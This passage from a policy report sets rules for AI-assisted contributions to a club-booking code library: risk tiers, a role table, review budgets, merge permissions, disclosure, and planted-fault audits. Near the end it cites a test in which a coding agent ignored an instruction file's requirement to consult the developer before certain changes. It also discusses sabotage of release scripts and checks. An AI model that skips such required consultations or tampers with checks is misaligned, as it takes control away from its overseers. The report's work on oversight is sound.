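- **Ordinary features**, such as the booking calendar (50 changes). A fault annoys members, but a club can usually put things right by hand.
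- **Payments, refunds and logins** (15 changes). A fault can take money or expose personal data for months.
- **The release script, the required tests and the settings of the checks** (5 changes). A fault here can reach every club at once or switch off the protection for everything else.

The refund code relies on helpers such as the date function, so the maintainers run a script that lists every file the payment and login code depends on, and they add those files to the third group. They also try to keep that group small, because if half the library ended up in it, they would not have time for the stricter checks and would start to skip them.

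### The role table

| Role | Help pages | Ordinary features | Payments, refunds, logins | Release script and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstormer | Allowed | Allowed, if a person verifies each new dependency | Allowed, if the contributor also gives a source for each fact the design relies on | As for payments |
| Test writer | Allowed | Allowed, if it works from the description | Allowed, if a person first writes the most important examples | Not allowed |
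| Reviewer | Allowed | Allowed, but a maintainer decides | Allowed, if two maintainers write down their own findings first | As for payments |
| Core author | Allowed | Allowed, if the contributor records the riskiest case, the right result and the actual one | Allowed, if a person can explain every line and a separate security review follows | Not allowed |

The most debatable entry lets AI write payment and login code. In the experiments described earlier, people working without AI also left many security flaws, so a ban would not make that code safe. A more cautious project could ban it anyway and lose little, because the ban would affect only 15 changes a month. The two bans in the last column are based on what a saboteur could do with the release script and the checks, since nobody has measured how often such sabotage happens.

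A maintainer has to be able to see in the pull request whether the contributor has met each condition. Hora and Robbes found that many project policies use vague terms, such as "significant" or "meaningful" use of AI, to say when contributors must disclose it. Two honest people could read such a rule differently, but they would find it much harder to disagree about whether a test case is missing.

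### Roles that one model may not combine

The library's rule reads:

> The model that wrote a change may comment on it, but its approval does not count. Tests it wrote do not count as required tests until a maintainer has compared their expected results with the description.

The rule still allows useful combinations of roles. *AI Coding Assistants*, the Linux kernel's guidance for AI tools, tells an assistant that finds a bug to write the fix too, preferably in the same session, because the model still has its reasoning available. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant must first try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, and afterwards check the fix. In the library, one model may do all of this, but somebody else has to judge the result.

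The maintainers often won't know which model wrote a change, so they treat every change as if their own AI reviewer had written it and never count that reviewer's approval toward the approvals a change needs.

### Volume limits

Each maintainer can spend about 15 hours a month on review, or 90 hours in all. Suppose reviewing a help page takes 10 minutes, an ordinary feature takes 45 minutes, and a change in the last two groups takes an hour from each of two people. The 100 changes then need 82.5 hours, so the library doesn't need a volume limit yet. If the number of changes rose by a fifth in every group, review would take 99 hours, which is more than the maintainers have.

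The rule therefore limits outside contributors when changes wait more than two weeks for review. Each may then have at most three pull requests open, of up to 400 lines each, until the queue clears. Letting AI approve the help pages alone would save only five hours, because they already take so little time.

The maintainers do not set a target for raising or lowering the number of changes. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, published in October with an introduction by Terkowitz (2026), contains a memo to Amazon's engineers about measuring work with AI. The memo calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes deeply flawed because they are disconnected from what matters, and warns that they could raise costs and complexity if managers turned them into targets. It also says that these measures currently correlate well with results, so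 they can still be a useful gauge. For the library, a sudden jump in pull requests is a reason to look at the queue, but it does not show whether the changes are good.

### Who may merge

Any maintainer except the author may merge a help page or an ordinary feature. Changes in the other two groups need approval from two maintainers other than the author. No agent may merge a change or publish a release.

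Amazon's response to a series of outages in March 2026 is a useful precedent, though people often describe it wrongly. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI are false. It also says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but that somebody deleted the reference before staff met to discuss the outages. Because these accounts conflict, outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed.

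The better-documented measure covered changes made with or without AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that for 90 days, Amazon required stricter review of changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. According to NDTV, two people had to review each change, and engineers had to document it and get approval in an internal tool. Such a rule applies whether or not anybody admits to using AI, and so does the library's requirement of two approvals.

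In the one incident that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool was acting as a brainstormer, so a rule about AI-written code would not have covered the mistake. NDTV also reports that an outage on 5 March, which led to 6.3 million lost orders, followed a change that somebody had deployed without formal approval. A second reviewer can't help if an engineer can skip the review, so the library needs its hosting site to block any merge that lacks the required approvals.

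### What contributors disclose

On the pull request form, everyone states which jobs AI did: design, code, tests, review or none. The form has no field for a percentage or the name of the model. Ryabitsev (2026) suggested something similar on the Linux kernel's mailing list, a label such as `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, which shows a reviewer how the contributor used AI.

The answer helps reviewers decide what to look at. If AI wrote both the code and the tests, the reviewer starts with the tests' expected results. If AI only suggested the design, the reviewer asks where the facts behind it came from. Except where the table entry is "not allowed", nobody rejects a change because of the answer alone, since such rejections would teach contributors to answer "none".

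### Three policies compared

We can use the model of released faults to compare this rule with the alternatives. The first policy is a cap of 60 changes a month with no role rule, the second is a role rule with no cap, and the third is both together.

Suppose that, with only the cap in place, agents write tests after reading their own code and maintainers merge whatever the AI reviewer accepts. The role rule requires agents to write tests from the description instead, and a person to read each change that the AI reviewer accepts.

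| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 100, or 60 with the cap | Assumption |
| Share faulty | 20% | Assumption |
| Missed by tests written after the code | 86% | Konstantinou and colleagues, difficult faults |
| Missed by tests written from the description | 75% | The same experiment |
| Missed by the AI reviewer | 47.3% | Shen, Zhang and Wang, Opus 5.5 at medium effort on Django patches |
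| Missed by the person | 61% | Dissanayake and colleagues, short Python tasks |
| The person does equally well on faults that the AI reviewer missed | Yes | Assumption |

Multiplying these gives:

Cap only: 60 × 0.20 × 0.86 × 0.473 = 4.9

Role rule only: 100 × 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.473 × 0.61 = 4.3

Both: 60 × 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.473 × 0.61 = 2.6

The rates come from different kinds of code, so the totals are rough. The lead of the role rule over the cap is also small enough to disappear when an assumption changes:

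| Policy | Faults released | If the person catches 28%, not 39% | If a person reads every change under all three policies | Sound changes let in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap only | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 48 |
| Role rule only | 4.3 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 80 |
| Both | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 48 |

The 28% figure is the share of silent defects that people in the same experiment fixed before seeing any results. The role rule beats the cap only if the person catches more than about 31% of the faults that the tests and the AI reviewer miss. Hurry or blind spots shared with the AI reviewer could push the person's rate below that.

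In the next column, which matters more, maintainers would read every change anyway. The cap is clearly better there, because the role rule only improves the tests and cuts released faults by about an eighth. Most of the rule's benefit in this model comes from ensuring that a person reads the code, so a project that already does this should expect much less from the rule.

The assumed 20% doesn't affect the ranking, since it multiplies every row equally. It would matter if one of the policies changed how often authors make mistakes.

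Counting only released faults favours caps, since a cap of zero would release none. But the cap of 60 also turns away 32 sound changes a month. For every 100 sound changes let in, the cap alone releases about 10 faults and the role rule about 5. The role rule still releases fewer when a person reads everything, but the difference is small, at 5.4 compared with 6.2. The six maintainers have enough time to review, so they adopt the role rule and keep the volume limit in reserve.

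### Enforcing the rule

The Linux kernel's experience shows how little a project can enforce with a label. Earlier in 2026, the project began asking contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with an `Assisted-by` line naming the AI tool and model version. In July, Brauner (2026) proposed shortening it to `Assisted-by: LLM`, because the names gave AI companies free advertising and gave maintainers little information. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October, about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the upcoming Linux version had the label, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others ignored it on purpose.

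The kernel's current guidance no longer mentions the label. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a change, but they want this in the accompanying message instead of the permanent record, according to the news site LWN, as quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). A message on the Linux kernel mailing list says the container system Kubernetes has a similar rule, which requires disclosure but forbids `Assisted-by` lines.

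One line survived in the kernel's rules. A person adds `Signed-off-by` to certify the right to submit the code, and the guidance forbids AI agents to add it. Every change needs this line, so a maintainer can see at once if it is missing. But a maintainer can't tell whether an AI label was left out, because changes made without AI have no label either. The library's form therefore makes everyone choose an answer, including "none", which prevents contributors from forgetting the label but not from lying.

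Instruction files are the next tool. Many coding agents read a file in the project, often called AGENTS.md, before they start work. The library's file lists the role table, the approved packages and the folders that agents must leave alone. The file helps when users want to comply, but agents don't always obey it. In a small test by Shukla and colleagues, Claude Code's instruction file required it to consult the developer before certain changes. An AI judge decided that four of the 11 changes needed this, and Claude Code asked about only two of those four. The researchers' own tool, which enforces limits outside the model, stopped for all four, and for two others that didn't need it. The test was too small for the rates to mean much, but an instruction file is plainly weaker than an enforced limit, because an agent can read the file and disregard it.

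Account permissions enforce the rule. The library's hosting site blocks a change from being merged until the required tests pass and the right number of maintainers have approved it. It also blocks any edit to the fourth group from an account that doesn't belong to a maintainer. An agent that works for a maintainer gets its own account, which can only open pull requests. If it used the maintainer's account, it could also merge them.

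None of this detects AI use. A developer who had dealt with suspected cases wrote on the kernel mailing list that contributors can simply deny using it, and that "there is no definite proof" even when the signs are obvious. So the maintainer doesn't investigate. If a change to the refund code looks machine-made and its author says "none", the maintainer asks for the worked examples and a conversation explaining each line, which the table requires anyway. An honest contributor who writes tidy code can provide both and isn't penalized. If the author can't provide them, the maintainer closes the pull request for that reason.

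Outsiders can't edit the files covered by the two bans in the last column, so the project doesn't need to detect violations by outsiders. It trusts the six maintainers to follow the bans.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejects any rule of the form "you can't use tools for X", and wants developers to understand their code whatever they used to write it. The table is mostly consistent with this view. Torvalds was responding to another kernel developer, Laurent Pinchart, who had argued that clear expectations about AI are necessary even if some people ignore them. Pinchart's argument is a fair defence of the unenforceable parts of the table.

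### Planting faults to test the rule

The comparison of policies depended on how many faults a person catches after the tests and the AI reviewer have missed them. The maintainers can measure this in their own project by planting faults.

One of the six maintainers prepares the audit and doesn't review. The maintainer creates a trial branch, a separate copy of the code that is never released, and writes changes that each contain one known fault. Some should be boundary mistakes, like a discount that starts at 11 sessions instead of 10. Others should be refunds that go wrong when the clocks change, missing permission checks, or a bad line in the release script. The maintainer puts every change through the required tests and the AI review and keeps 20 that pass both.

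Ten sound changes go into the same queue so the audit also measures false rejections. The other five maintainers review six changes each, following the normal rule. At 45 minutes per change, that takes each of them four and a half hours, so running the audit twice a year is probably enough.

All six have to agree to this beforehand. In 2021, the Linux kernel's maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent deliberately flawed changes without permission.

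If the reviewers catch 8 of the 20 faults, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. The role rule overtakes the cap at 31%, well inside that range, so 20 faults can't settle which policy is better. With 40 caught out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 30% to 50%. But the library would need five audits to reach 100 faults, and by then the models and perhaps the maintainers would have changed.

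The same caution applies to improvements. If the next audit finds 13 of 20, the rise from 8 could still be chance.

The result probably also overstates how well reviewers normally perform, because they look harder than usual when they know about an audit. It could also understate their performance if the maintainer chose faults that are harder to spot than the ones contributors normally make. The interval doesn't account for either possibility.

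The list of missed faults is often more useful than the rate. If reviewers miss all five faults in the release script, the true catch rate there could still be as high as 52%. But a saboteur needs only one weak place, and the maintainers can strengthen this one without better statistics. For each missed fault, they add a test or a question for reviewers, and use new faults next time.

### When to widen or narrow a role

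The maintainers set the conditions before the first audit so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result. They want reviewers to catch at least half of the planted faults in a part of the library before AI gets a larger role there. With 20 planted faults, reviewers must catch at least 15 for the whole 95% interval to lie above 50%. The whole interval lies below 50% if they catch 5 or fewer.

| Result in that part | Decision |
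|---|---|
| 15 or more of 20 caught, and no serious fault released in six months | Widen one role by one step |
| 6 to 14 caught | Leave the rule alone and fix what the audit exposed |
| 5 or fewer caught | Narrow the role, or add a check |
| A serious fault reaches users | Suspend the role in that part until the maintainers know which check failed |

One step might mean dropping the second approval for refunds but keeping it for logins. A score of 8 out of 20 would leave the table unchanged, but it would be no reason to relax. A single serious fault is weak evidence about the overall rate, but it still justifies a suspension, because the maintainers can lift one within a week, while money taken from members is harder to put right. If the AI reviewer's model has changed, they also repeat the audit before widening a role, since the old result no longer applies to the check they use.

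Between audits, some signs suggest that people are no longer following the rule:

- Only a few contributors report using AI. Amplifying's count found an agent's mark on almost 18% of public pull requests, so a much lower figure here would be suspicious.
- Contributors keep recording the same easy test case.
- Maintainers approve changes to the payment code within minutes, or can't explain a change they approved last month.
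- Pull requests cluster just below 400 lines while the volume limit is on.
- Maintainers often use their administrator rights to get around a check.

The last sign may mean the check is badly designed, not that the maintainers are careless. If the check blocks sound changes every week, the maintainers should repair or remove it. A check that has stopped nothing in six months is harder to judge, because it may be useless or contributors may not have made the kind of mistake it is meant to catch. The maintainers can find out quickly by planting two or three such mistakes in the trial branch.
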